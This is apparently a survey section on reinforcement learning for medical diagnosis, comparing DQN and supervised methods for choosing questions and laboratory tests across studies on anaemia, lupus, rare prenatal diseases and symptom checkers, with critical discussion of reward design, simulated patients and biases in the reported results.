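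The text search adds up the relevance scores of the pages that each sentence retrieves, and lists the top five as diagnoses. It needs no labelled cases, and it found 11 of the 30 diagnoses, one more than the DQN. Its F1 was lower, partly because it always lists five diagnoses, which limits its precision to 20% when only one is correct. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that RL can learn from 30 cases which suggestions to discard, but no evidence that it finds more diagnoses than the text search.

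### Experts' probabilities for rare diseases

Labelled cases are hardest to find for rare diseases, since even a large hospital may see only a few patients with each. *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for a Rare Disease Diagnostic Task* (Besson, Allassonnière and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for ultrasound examinations in pregnancy. When a doctor notices an abnormality in the fetus, the tool suggests what to look for next. It covers 81 diseases and 220 symptoms.

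Doctors at Necker Hospital in Paris used the medical literature to estimate how common each disease is and how often it causes each of its symptoms. No disease has more than 19 listed symptoms, so the tool needs at most about 1,500 symptom probabilities. The policy trains on examinations that a program simulates from these probabilities, so it can start without any labelled patients.

The state marks each of the 220 symptoms as present, absent or not yet checked. Each action checks one symptom, for a reward of −1. There is no action for giving a diagnosis, because the examination ends automatically when uncertainty about the disease D falls below a threshold ε:

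$$H(D\mid s)=-\sum_d P(d\mid s)\log P(d\mid s)\le\epsilon$$

The entropy H is zero when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The earlier stopping example assigned penalties to tests and mistakes so that they could be weighed against each other. Besson and colleagues did not want to make that trade-off because they considered a wrong diagnosis far worse than an extra check. Doctors can help choose ε before training by reviewing cases where the tool would stop and judging whether that is too early. Once it stops, they can confirm its suggestion with a further test such as amniocentesis.

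Besson and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶, an extremely strict threshold. If two diseases remain, the less likely one must have a probability below one in ten million. Published estimates for rare diseases do not justify that much confidence, so the tool could reach its threshold and still be wrong.

Each of the 220 symptoms has three possible values, which gives about 10¹⁰⁵ states, too many for an ordinary DQN to handle. Besson and colleagues split the task into 220 smaller ones, one for each symptom that a doctor might notice first. They assumed that this first symptom is typical of the disease, which rules out most diseases and leaves fewer symptoms to check. They solved the smaller of these tasks first. When a simulated examination in a larger task found a symptom whose own task they had already solved, the program ended the simulation and used that task's network to predict how many checks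 remained.

On the full task, this method needed 40 checks on average. A standard decision tree, which always picks the check that reduces uncertainty most at that step, needed 89. A DQN trained from scratch on the full task needed 117 and hardly improved during training.

Much of the improvement may be possible without a deep network. Besson and colleagues also used RL to set the three weights of a simple policy, which scores each symptom on how much a check would reduce uncertainty, how likely the symptom is to be present, and whether it is typical of the leading diagnosis. On some tasks this policy needed half as many checks as the decision tree, and on the smallest ones it came close to the best possible policy. In a task with 26 remaining symptoms, the DQN needed 20,000 simulated examinations to match the simple policy, which had been trained on 1,000.

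These figures measure how quickly a policy reaches a confident diagnosis when patients match the experts' probabilities exactly, not how often it diagnoses real patients correctly. Fewer labels were needed because of the experts' estimates, which the decision tree also used, while RL shortened the examination.

The experts' estimates give the frequency of each symptom in a disease, but not how often symptoms occur together. If a disease had three independent symptoms, each present in half of patients, one patient in eight would have none of them. Besson and colleagues considered this impossible for the diseases in their database, which doctors recognise by combinations of symptoms. Some pairs of symptoms, such as an abnormally small head and an abnormally large one, can never occur together.

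Counting combinations in real patients would take far too many cases, since 19 symptoms can combine in 524,288 ways. Besson and colleagues therefore look for the probabilities π of the combinations that maximise

$$\sum_j N_j\log\pi_j+\eta\left[H(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_i^{\text{expert}}\,\|\,P_i\right)\right]$$

N_j is the number of real patients with combination j, so the first term favours combinations that doctors have seen. The entropy H(π) keeps the probabilities of unseen combinations from dropping to zero. The last term, a measure of distance between probabilities, penalises departures from the experts' estimate for each symptom i, and λ_i is larger where the experts are more confident. The weight η sets how much these two terms count relative to the patient data. As patients accumulate, their data gradually outweigh the experts' estimates.

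Besson and colleagues tested the formula on an invented disease with eight symptoms, using fewer than 500 simulated patients and deliberately inaccurate expert estimates. With a small η, the result followed the few observed cases too closely and stayed far from the true probabilities, whereas with a larger η it moved steadily towards them. Simple counting did worst because it treated every combination of symptoms that had not yet appeared as impossible.

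### Learning a sequence of blood tests

Anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, has many causes, which doctors usually tell apart with a series of blood tests. In *Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2023) trained a DQN to choose the tests. They used 70,000 synthetic patients with up to 17 recorded features, such as haemoglobin, sex and iron levels. A decision tree adapted from medical guidelines assigned each patient to one of eight classes, including "no anaemia" and "inconclusive".

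The state holds the values the system has requested so far, with −1 for the rest. An action requests a value or gives a diagnosis. The reward is +1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one. There is no penalty for requesting a new value, but requesting the same one twice ends the episode with a reward of −1.

A basic DQN correctly diagnosed 89.3% of test patients on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between training runs. The best version reached 96.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and it replays the most informative past steps more often. Muyama and colleagues think the replay method helped because most steps give zero reward, and the informative ones are mainly the diagnoses.

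Ordinary classifiers, which saw all the features at once, generally did better. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 99.9%, and a supervised neural network scored 98.0%. Tree-based methods had an advantage because a decision tree had produced the labels. The DQN averaged only 4.6 steps per episode, including the diagnosis. Many of its errors were borderline. For example, the men it wrongly called healthy had an average haemoglobin of 12.98, just below the cutoff of 13.

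*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records* (Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet, 2024) added lupus, an autoimmune disease that doctors diagnose with a points system. A patient must first test positive for a certain type of antibody. Other findings then add points, and a total of 10 or more means lupus. Only the highest score in each category counts, so a patient with both delirium (2 points) and a seizure (5 points) gets 5 points for the two.

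The findings range from a symptom the patient can report to a kidney biopsy, so the researchers gave each one a price. Lower prices led to longer episodes and higher accuracy. Their most accurate DQN was right 98.8% of the time but took 22 steps on average. A version selected for short, cheap episodes as well as accuracy was right 96.4% of the time and took 9.6 steps. The ordinary classifiers, which used every finding, scored between 99.4% and 99.9%.

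The policies that ordered fewer tests sometimes stopped too soon. One missed 130 cases of lupus, mainly because it gave its answer before checking findings that would have taken the patient past 10 points. In the most common of these episodes, it had checked 15 findings and skipped nine. It also made the opposite mistake, diagnosing lupus after two positive antibody tests that together fell short of 10 points. The reward makes both forms of premature closure more likely because it penalizes every extra test and treats a missed case of lupus as no worse than a false diagnosis.

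### Noise, gaps and small training sets

Real records contain errors and gaps, so Muyama and colleagues added both to the training data but left the test patients' data clean. The experiments therefore measure how well each method learns from flawed records, but they don't test it on patients whose own records have errors or gaps.

For anaemia, tree-based classifiers still outperformed the DQN when the training data had only errors or only gaps, but the DQN outperformed every classifier when the data had both. For lupus, the DQN beat the tree-based methods on data with errors, gaps or both, but the supervised neural network was more accurate still. This suggests that the DQN's robustness comes more from its neural network than from RL. Muyama and colleagues also credit the network, and suggest that noise in training keeps it from memorising its examples.

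They then reduced the number of training patients to see whether the method might suit rare diseases. At every training set size, the random forest was more accurate than the DQN for anaemia but less accurate for lupus. The DQN still performed reasonably well with about 600 patients, though its results varied more between runs.

The lupus result is the best evidence in these studies that RL can do more with few labels. But the comparison left out the supervised neural network, which had been the strongest method on lupus throughout. The lupus labels also came from a points system with no exceptions, which is easier to learn from a few hundred examples than different doctors' diagnoses would be.

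### From invented patients to real ones

In *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data*, Muyama, Lu and colleagues (2024) moved to the records of 1,127 patients at the Georges Pompidou European Hospital in Paris. The labels came from diagnosis codes and from a program that searched doctors' notes for anaemia terms. In a check of 100 notes, 86% of the diagnoses the program picked out were correct. Such labels take little expert time, but some are wrong. A quarter of the patients labelled "no anaemia" had a haemoglobin of 12.4 or less, although the earlier decision tree's cutoff for anaemia in men was 13. Some of these patients probably had unrecorded mild anaemia.

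The researchers also created 69,879 invented patients, using a decision tree that a hospital specialist helped design. They trained one DQN on the invented patients, another on the real ones, and a third on the invented patients first and then the real ones (fine-tuning). Each new test now carried a penalty, about 0.05 with 11 features, compared with 1 for a wrong diagnosis. Judging by the scores below, the test set had 114 real patients.

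| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's decision tree | 57.0% | 27.9% | 3.2 |
| Decision tree learned from real patients | 81.9% | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 57.3% | all features |
| XGBoost, another tree-based method | 84.2% | 61.8% | all features |
| DQN, invented patients only | 57.0% | 33.3% | 3.2 |
| DQN, real patients only | 78.9% | 48.2% | 3.3 |
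| DQN, fine-tuned, version chosen by accuracy | 81.6% | 51.8% | 3.0 |
| DQN, fine-tuned, version chosen by F1 | 78.1% | 53.0% | 3.1 |
| DQN, fine-tuned, version chosen by ROC-AUC | 77.2% | 63.5% | 3.2 |

The DQN trained only on invented patients did no better on real patients than a system that always answers "no anaemia", which would be right about 58% of the time. Its 99% score on invented patients was almost no guide to its performance in the hospital. The invented patients were also unrealistic in simple ways. Their average level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was 201 mg/L, compared with 47 mg/L in the real patients.

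Muyama and colleagues report the last row as their best result because its F1, 63.5%, is the highest in the study. The three fine-tuned rows are versions of one DQN saved at different points in training. The researchers chose one version by its accuracy on a separate validation set, one by its F1 and one by its ROC-AUC (a measure of how well a method separates the classes). The version chosen by F1 had an F1 of 53.0% on the test patients, lower than the random forest, XGBoost and the learned tree. The last row is the version chosen by ROC-AUC. Because the researchers singled it out for its test score, its result probably overstates how well the DQN would do on new patients.

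F1 is also unstable here because it averages the scores of eight classes with equal weight, and two of those classes had only one test patient each. A single patient can therefore change it by around ten points.

Accuracy is a steadier measure, and the random forest leads on it by six to eleven patients out of 114. The DQN was less accurate but needed very few tests, since its three steps are usually two tests and a diagnosis. The learned decision tree took more than three times as many steps, although some may be repeated looks at the same test result.

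Fine-tuning helped with some of the rarer conditions. In sickle cell anaemia, the fine-tuned DQN caught 83% of patients, up from 65% when it was trained only on real patients. Invented patients may therefore be an easy way to add expert knowledge when labels are scarce. Muyama and colleagues don't report how much a classifier would gain from the same invented patients, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from RL. Training the fine-tuned DQN took more than six hours, compared with under a tenth of a second for the random forest.

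### Choosing laboratory panels by price

Laboratories usually sell tests in panels, such as a complete blood count. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies to choose panels for three tasks. One task was to detect abnormal levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, in 43,472 hospital patients. The other two used MIMIC records to predict kidney injury in 23,950 intensive-care stays and death in 5,783 patients with sepsis. The state contains the test results so far, and the actions are to order a panel or to predict "positive" or "negative".

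Only 9% to 17% of the patients were positive, so a system could score well on accuracy by calling everyone negative. The researchers used F1 instead. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 is awkward for RL, which adds up rewards patient by patient. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a policy finds 50 of them and raises 50 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.5. Finding one more ill patient would raise F1 by 0.0075, and one more false alarm would lower it by 0.0025, so a detected case is worth three false alarms. For a policy that finds 90 and raises 10 false alarms, F1 is 0.9 and a detected case is worth about 1.2 false alarms. The value of a correct answer for one patient depends on how the policy does with all the others, so no fixed reward per patient adds up to F1.

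Yu and colleagues get around this by noting that F1 always rises if a policy gains true positives without losing true negatives, or the reverse. The policy with the best F1 for a given budget must therefore have as many true negatives as possible for its number of true positives and its cost. They prove that every such policy maximises

$$TN+\lambda\,TP+\rho\,\text{Cost}$$

for some λ ≥ 0 and ρ ≤ 0. This is an ordinary sum of rewards: 1 for each true negative, λ for each true positive, and a charge for each panel in proportion to its price. Nobody knows the right λ and ρ in advance, so the researchers trained policies for 190 pairs of values, measured the F1 and cost of each, and kept the best at each cost. They call this reward shaping. Unlike the shaping described earlier, which leaves the best policy unchanged, it changes the policy on purpose.

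The method also shows how maximising F1 weighs missed cases against false alarms. At the policy with the highest F1, the weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm, λ, equals 2/F1 − 1. For kidney injury, where F1 was about 0.5, a missed case counts as much as three false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed case twenty times as bad as a false alarm should set λ to 20 instead of maximising F1.

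RL trains only the policy, the part of the system that chooses the next panel of tests. A separate network fills in the results of tests that the policy has not ordered, and a supervised classifier turns the completed record into a probability of illness. The table gives F1 and the average cost of tests per patient. The first two columns show the best supervised model that used all the panels and the best that used the same two panels for everyone (a complete blood count and a metabolic panel).

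| Task | All panels | Two fixed panels | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ferritin | 0.627 at $290 | 0.571 at $92 | 0.624 at $62 |
| Kidney injury | 0.494 at $591 | 0.491 at $92 | 0.495 at $97 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.517 at $591 | 0.502 at $92 | 0.562 at $90 |

RL matched or beat the F1 score from using the full set of panels, and it cost 79% to 85% less. Choosing panels for each patient individually clearly helped on ferritin. When the researchers instead gave every patient the two panels that RL chose most often, F1 fell to 0.585 and the cost rose to $74.

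For kidney injury, two fixed panels did almost as well as RL and cost $5 less. Most of the saving relative to the $591 total comes from not ordering the arterial blood gas panel, which costs $473. A rule never to order it would save 80% without any learning. A version of the RL system with a pretrained classifier did somewhat better, with an F1 of 0.519 at $90.

The gain on sepsis is larger, but the test set had only 579 patients, of whom about 84 died. The fixed panels also did better on another measure. For a randomly chosen pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the best fixed-panel model gave the patient who died the higher risk score 88% of the time, compared with 84.5% for RL.

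The study doesn't show whether RL can learn from few labels, because its training sets ranged from 4,335 to 32,602 patients. The labels were laboratory values and outcomes already in the records, so there was little need to use fewer of them. The results better support using RL to reduce the number of tests.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Stored records cannot show what a test would have found in a patient who was not tested. These gaps would do little harm if doctors chose tests at random, but doctors order a test because something about the patient makes them suspect a disease. The reason for their suspicion, such as the patient's complexion or a remark about a relative, is often missing from the data.

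Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. Doctors order a test for the 100 who look unwell, and 40 test positive. Of the other 900, only nine would have tested positive. The positive rate in the records is therefore 40%, while the rate among all 1,000 patients is 4.9%. A policy that learns from these records will greatly overestimate how often the test is positive, because it learns P(result | record, test ordered) instead of P(result | record). The two are equal only if doctors' reasons for ordering the test are all in the record or are unrelated to its result.

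The Paris hospital data contain an extreme example. Of 226 patients with sickle cell anaemia, 147 had a positive sickle cell test on record, and nobody in the dataset had a negative one. A policy that requests this test gets either a positive result, which settles the diagnosis, or a blank. Most new patients would test negative, a result that never appears in the real records. The hospital is also a reference centre for sickle cell disease, so many of these patients may have arrived already diagnosed.

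Gaps in the records can also distort comparisons between methods. The expert's decision tree identified none of the sickle cell patients in the test set and classified most of them as "inconclusive", most often because a ferritin result it needed was missing. In a clinic, a doctor would have ordered the test. The tree would probably still have missed these patients, because it checks for sickle cell disease only when red blood cells are larger than theirs were. But missing results may have prevented it from correctly diagnosing other patients. The DQN had learned from the same hospital's records which results were likely to be available, which would not help a doctor who can order any test.

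Health records contain results only for the tests doctors ordered, and predicting the missing results does not solve this problem. Yu and colleagues trained their network to predict missing results by hiding known values at random. This works if the results of skipped tests resemble those of the tests doctors ordered, which can't be checked from the records. The artificial gaps in Muyama and colleagues' invented patients don't test this either, since no doctor had decided which tests to leave out. Besson and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking how often a disease causes a symptom, regardless of who looked for it. To measure the results of skipped tests directly, a hospital would have to run them on some patients who would not normally get them.

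Both studies of real hospital data replayed old records, and neither had clinicians order tests on a policy's advice. A newer Baidu project, *Dr. Assistant* (2026), uses RL and structured examples of diagnostic reasoning to improve the questions a system asks. Asking patients questions avoids one limit of stored results, because a patient can answer a question that no doctor has asked before.

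## Experiments with simulated patients who report symptoms

A symptom checker is a program that asks about a patient's symptoms and then names a likely disease. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of consultations, so researchers train symptom checkers on simulated patients. The results depend heavily on where the simulated answers come from.

### One consultation as an episode

*REFUEL* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical set-up. The state is a list with one number per symptom: 1 if the patient has it, −1 if not, and 0 if the system hasn't asked about it. Each action either asks about one symptom or diagnoses one disease. The patient starts by reporting one symptom. A correct diagnosis earns +1 and a wrong one −1. A question earns 0, unless the system has reached its limit on questions, when it earns −1 and ends the episode.

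An example episode can be built from the record of a child with bronchitis that *Diaformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses as an illustration. The first report mentioned a cough and a runny nose, and the consultation then established a sore throat, a fever and no harsh breathing. Suppose the system covers only six symptoms, in the order cough, runny nose, fever, sore throat, harsh breathing, vomiting. The state starts as [1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The system asks about fever, the simulated patient looks up the answer and replies yes, and the state becomes [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. It asks about harsh breathing, the answer is no, and the state becomes [1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 0]. It then diagnoses bronchitis and receives +1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 0.98 at the start of the episode. If the system had asked about vomiting, the patient would have answered "not sure", because the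 record doesn't mention it.

Peng and colleagues do not charge for each question, because they found it difficult to decide how large the penalty should be. They rely on the discount factor to keep consultations short. Kao, Tang and Chang (2018), in *Context-Aware Symptom Checking for Disease Diagnosis Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this works when a correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The value of a diagnosis is then simply the probability that it is right. If p is that probability now, and p′ is the accuracy to expect after one more question, the system should ask when

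$$\gamma p' > p$$

With γ = 0.99 and p = 50%, a question is worthwhile if it raises the expected accuracy above 50.5%.

The −1 for a wrong answer in REFUEL changes this slightly, because a diagnosis then has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is negative when the system is more likely to be wrong than right, and discounting shrinks a later loss. At p = 40%, answering now is worth −0.2, while asking a useless question first is worth −0.198. The system therefore has a small incentive to keep asking, within the limit, while it is unsure. Under both sets of rewards, the system receives the same reward for missing a heart attack as for missing a cold.

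### From 73 diseases to 400

Tang and colleagues built the first of these systems in 2016. Liu and colleagues describe it as 11 DQNs, each covering an area such as the head, neck or arm. The patient's first symptom determined which network ran the whole consultation. With 73 diseases, the system's first choice was right for 48% of simulated patients. Kao and colleagues compare this with an average of 34% for online symptom checkers in a Harvard survey, although the survey used different patients and the checkers covered different diseases, in one case 830 of them.

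Kao and colleagues added a master network that chooses a body area at every step, because a network that covers only the neck can't diagnose a disease of the chest. They also gave the system context such as the patient's age and sex and the time of year. They report that accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with 50 common diseases and by 5 points with 100. An earlier version of their symptom checker was part of the DeepQ Tricorder, which won second prize in the Qualcomm Tricorder XPrize, a competition for portable diagnostic devices. The prize was for the whole device, so it is little evidence about the symptom checker alone.

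Accuracy still fell quickly as the number of diseases grew. According to Peng and colleagues, Kao's system was right 63.6% of the time with 73 diseases and 26.3% with 255. One reason is that each patient has very few symptoms. In REFUEL's largest test, with 400 diseases, the average patient had 3.2 of 354 possible symptoms and mentioned one at the start. A random question had about a 0.6% chance of finding another. Ordinary RL so rarely reached a correct diagnosis that it had almost nothing to learn from, and its final accuracy was 0.74%, compared with 0.25% for guessing.

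Peng and colleagues added a bonus for finding symptoms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is 0.99 and Φ is 0.25 times the number of symptoms found so far. When the system knows one symptom, a "yes" to the next question adds 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.245 to the reward and a "no" subtracts 0.0025. A bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged if the accumulated total is subtracted when the episode ends. Peng and colleagues left out this final subtraction because the results were better without it, though they have no theoretical explanation for the improvement. The system therefore keeps roughly 0.25 for each symptom it finds, whatever it diagnoses, which is an eighth of the difference in reward between a right diagnosis and a wrong one.

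They also gave the network a second task, which is to reconstruct the patient's full list of symptoms from the answers so far. Training minimises

$$-\sum_j\left[x_j\log z_j+(1-x_j)\log(1-z_j)\right]$$

where x_j is 1 if the patient has symptom j and 0 otherwise, and z_j is the network's estimate. This is supervised learning. It corrects the network on hundreds of symptoms at every step, whereas the diagnosis provides only one number at the end.

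With both changes, accuracy over 400 diseases rose from 0.74% to 43.8%, and the correct disease was among the system's top five for 67.1% of patients. With 255 diseases its first choice was right 50.7% of the time, almost twice as often as Kao's system. Peng and colleagues write that more than ten hospitals use REFUEL, but they give no results from those hospitals.

*Effective Medical Test Suggestions Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2019) also lets the system order laboratory tests. After a few questions, the system can order any combination of 36 tests at once, to spare the patient repeated visits. There are about 69 billion combinations, so the network gives each test its own probability and orders those at 50% or above.

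With 200 diseases, the system ordered tests for 48% of patients, an average of 4.77 tests each. The correct disease was in its top five for 89.75% of patients, compared with 80.88% for REFUEL, which had no test results. This shows that the tests are informative. Showing that RL is good at choosing them would also require a comparison with a fixed panel of about five tests, or with five random ones.

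The reward strongly favours testing. Each test subtracts 0.0084, but every abnormal result adds 0.1915, even if the diagnosis would have been the same without it. A test therefore raises the expected reward if it has at least a 4.4% chance of coming back abnormal. This may help explain why the system found 93% of the abnormal results in its patients.

### A million patients from one table

Peng and colleagues generated simulated patients from a table that gives the probability of each of 376 symptoms in each of 650 diseases. The program picked a disease and then made a separate random draw for each symptom. A patient with a common cold, for example, had an 85% chance of a cough and an 82% chance of a sore throat. Chen, Tang and colleagues did the same with tables from a hospital. Both groups trained on a million simulated patients. No expert had to label them, because the program chose each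 patient's disease before generating the symptoms.

This is a large saving in labels, but it comes from the table, as it did for the prenatal ultrasound tool of Besson and colleagues. A million generated patients contain no medical knowledge beyond the roughly 244,000 probabilities behind them. And since the symptoms are independent draws, Bayes' rule gives the best possible diagnosis directly:

$$P(d\mid x)\propto P(d)\prod_j P(x_j\mid d)$$

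The product covers the symptoms the system has asked about. RL can improve on this only by finding a better order for the questions. A high score shows that the system has learned the table, but real patients may differ from it in many ways, such as having symptoms that tend to occur together.

Both groups also made every disease equally common. Suppose two diseases fit a patient's answers equally well, but one is a hundred times more common than the other. The system learns to give each a 50% chance, when the common one should get 99%.

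### Rewarding a doctor's list

Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, argue that naming one disease is the wrong goal. A doctor who has only talked to a patient usually can't be sure of the cause, so she keeps a short list of possible diseases, called a differential diagnosis. She also asks about dangerous diseases early, even unlikely ones, to rule them out.

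Their experiments use DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients that they released the same year. It covers 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history, with over a million patients for training and about 140,000 for testing. Some questions have answers other than yes or no, such as where the pain is or how strong it is on a scale of 1 to 10. Each patient comes with a differential diagnosis as well as the true disease, and each disease has a severity rating.

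In their system, CASANDE, a classifier updates the list after every answer, while a variant of DQN chooses the next question or stops. Early in the consultation, the system earns extra reward for answers that change the list a lot. Later it earns reward for getting closer to the correct list:

$$w(t)\left[\mathrm{CE}(b_t,y)-\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(b_{t+1},y)\right]$$

Here b_t is the set of disease probabilities at step t, y is the correct list, CE measures the mismatch between them, and the weight w(t) grows during the consultation. The agent also gets a reward for ruling out severe diseases that don't belong on the list. When the consultation ends, it gets a final reward that depends on how good its list is and whether it includes the severe diseases that do belong.

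The researchers trained each method twice, once on the full lists and once on the true disease only. The table shows the F1 score of the resulting lists.

| Method | How it learns to ask | Trained on lists | Trained on one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASANDE | RL | 94.2% | 30.8% |
| AARLC | RL | 78.2% | 31.3% |
| BASD | supervised | 83.7% | 31.3% |
| Diaformer | supervised | 83.3% | 30.4% |

The choice of label affected results far more than the choice between RL and supervised learning, including for severe diseases. On a score that combines correct inclusions and exclusions, CASANDE got 73.9% when trained on lists of diseases and 10.6% when trained on single diseases. The next best method got 69.4%.

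CASANDE's lead does not seem to come from the rewards that imitate a doctor. When the researchers removed all of them, F1 fell by about one point, to 93.1%, and the severe-disease score barely changed. Consultations were also about two questions shorter.

Naming only the true disease is easy on DDXPlus. A method that uses Bayes' rule and needs no training ranked the right disease first for 99.5% of patients, after an average of 5.5 questions. The quality of CASANDE's lists of possible diagnoses is harder to judge. A doctor who reviewed 20 of its consultations found the information it gathered helpful, but could not say definitively whether the diagnoses were good, because he would have considered diseases outside the dataset's 49. Fansi Tchango and colleagues acknowledge that results on synthetic patients may not carry over to real ones.

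### Training on real dialogues

Wei and colleagues (2018) were the first to train a DQN on real consultations, which came from the children's section of Baidu's Muzhi health website. Their dataset, MuZhi, has 710 cases, 66 symptoms and four diseases. A similar dataset from another Chinese website, Dxy, has 527 cases, 41 symptoms and five diseases. Each record lists the symptoms reported at the start, those that came up during the consultation, and the diagnosis.

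*MTDiag* (Hou, Cen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on MuZhi, a standard classifier was right 59% of the time when given only the first report and 71% of the time when given every recorded symptom. The DQN reached 65% after an average of 3.1 questions, so its questions achieved about half the improvement that came from having every recorded symptom.

The DQN probably got no useful answer to most of its questions. Lin and colleagues found that the simulator built from MuZhi had a yes or no on record for only 8.5% of the possible questions. Their own simulator fills many of these gaps by borrowing the answer from a similar patient with the same disease, which raised the share to 42.5%. To test this method, they hid some of the answers that doctors had obtained, and the simulator reproduced 62% of them.

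With this simulator, a DQN was 84.5% accurate on MuZhi, but only 69.7% accurate when the simulated patients in the test also drew on records held back from training. The accuracy of Lin and colleagues' RL system fell less, from 88.8% to 78.4%. Their system is designed to keep asking questions until the leading disease is clearly ahead of all the others, which guards directly against premature closure. When it reached that point before running out of questions, it was right 91% of the time, even in the test with held-back records. All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because the simulator borrows answers from patients with the same disease, and those answers tend to be typical of it.

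### The supervised challenge

Other researchers doubted that the task needed RL. In *NeuralSympCheck*, Nesterov, Ibragimov and colleagues (2022) wrote that RL had produced the best results so far but was difficult to develop and train, so they proposed a supervised method instead. Diaformer learns to continue a list of symptoms, much as a language model continues a sentence.

MTDiag turns each dialogue into several labelled examples. The consultation for the child with bronchitis established three further facts (sore throat, fever, no harsh breathing). Any subset of these could be known at a given moment, which makes 2³ = 8 examples. In each one, the network takes the known facts as input and predicts which symptoms are still to come up in the dialogue. A dialogue with k such facts gives up to 2ᵏ examples. With a new patient, the system asks about the symptom with the highest predicted probability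 and stops when no probability is above a threshold. A separate classifier then makes the diagnosis.

Hou and colleagues argue that RL is unstable and uses data inefficiently because it learns mainly from the final reward, whereas MTDiag learns from every symptom in the record. RL does have this weakness, and the reconstruction task in REFUEL was one way to address it. However, the eight examples share a single diagnosis, so they add no information about the disease.

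*Scalable Online Disease Diagnosis via Multi-Model-Fused Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2022) presents MMF-AC, a hybrid in which RL chooses the questions and a supervised model makes the diagnosis. The reward for a question depends on how much the symptom would change the diagnosis model's error. A "no" that separates two similar diseases can therefore earn a reward, whereas REFUEL gives its bonus only for a "yes".

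The table gives accuracy, with the average number of questions in brackets. PPO is an RL method that changes the policy in small steps. Each synthetic patient has one of 90 diseases and is based on data from SymCAT, a public database of symptoms and diseases.

| Method | MuZhi | Dxy | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL: DQN | 65.0% (3.1) | 73.1% (2.9) | 35.6% (2.0) |
| RL: PPO | 73.2% (6.3) | 74.6% (3.3) | 61.8% (12.6) |
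| Hybrid: MMF-AC | 73.9% (4.5) | 82.7% (6.1) | – |
| Supervised: Diaformer | 74.2% (15.3) | 82.9% (13.1) | 73.3% (13.7) |
| Supervised: MTDiag | 75.9% (17.9) | 85.4% (12.5) | 75.4% (15.1) |
| MTDiag, at most 5 questions | 72.6% (5.0) | 76.1% (5.0) | 51.1% (5.0) |

MTDiag is the most accurate on all three datasets, but it asks many more questions than the RL systems. With a limit of five questions, it still beats the DQN on MuZhi by about 8 points but does not beat MMF-AC. On Dxy, MMF-AC reached 82.7% accuracy with six questions, while MTDiag needed about ten to reach 81.9%. So supervised learning has a clear lead over the early RL systems, but not over a hybrid that includes a supervised model.

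The real datasets are too small to rank the best methods. MuZhi has 142 test cases, so the 95% interval around a score of 74% extends about 7 points either way. The gap there between MMF-AC and the five-question version of MTDiag is two patients. Diaformer's original results are also biased upward, because Chen, Li and colleagues averaged the best test score from each of five runs.

Hou and colleagues also did not test data efficiency directly by training on fewer dialogues. MTDiag beat PPO by about 3 points on MuZhi and 11 on Dxy, which each have a few hundred training cases, and by about 14 on the synthetic patients, which have 24,000. The lead was largest where there was most training data, which suggests that learning from little data is not MTDiag's main strength, although the datasets also differ in the number of diseases.

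The simulator also gives methods like MTDiag an advantage, because a system gets more answers if it predicts what the doctor asked.

On larger tables of generated patients, MMF-AC outperformed REFUEL. With 400 diseases from SymCAT, MMF-AC diagnosed 45.8% of patients correctly and REFUEL 43.0%, though MMF-AC asked 14.7 questions on average and REFUEL 8.9. With 500 diseases and 1,901 symptoms from a database of rare diseases, MMF-AC was correct for 88.4% of patients and REFUEL for 64.3%, and MMF-AC asked fewer questions. But BSODA, a method without RL, also beat REFUEL on both tests, with 44.6% and 76.2%.

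MTDiag is used in an online consultation service with hundreds of thousands of users a day. It offers likely symptoms as tick boxes, then passes the user's answers and a suggested diagnosis to a doctor. Hou and colleagues do not report how often the doctors agree with the suggested diagnosis.

### Few annotated cases

In *Building Conversational Diagnosis Systems for Fine-grained Diseases using Few Annotated Data*, Song, Ju and colleagues (2022) tried RL with few labels on a harder problem. They had 245 health records annotated by doctors, covering eight groups of heart and circulatory diseases, and 10,000 unannotated online dialogues. Telling these diseases apart requires details such as how often a symptom occurs or whether it follows exercise. With 121 symptoms and five attributes for each, the system had 605 possible questions.

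The annotated records supply the simulated patients. The unannotated dialogues go into the DQN's replay buffer as steps, each with the facts known so far, the next question, and a reward that is positive if the patient answered yes. The system can therefore start from questions that people asked instead of random ones. Song and colleagues also increase the rewards for questions that are typical of only a few diseases.

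The system diagnosed 31.9% of patients correctly, compared with 28.5% for a DQN that used only the annotated records. Without the adjusted rewards, the extra dialogues lowered accuracy to 27.0%. The improvement is about as large as the variation between training runs. Over five runs, the plain DQN scored between 24.0% and 33.1%, and the full system between 28.8% and 36.1%.

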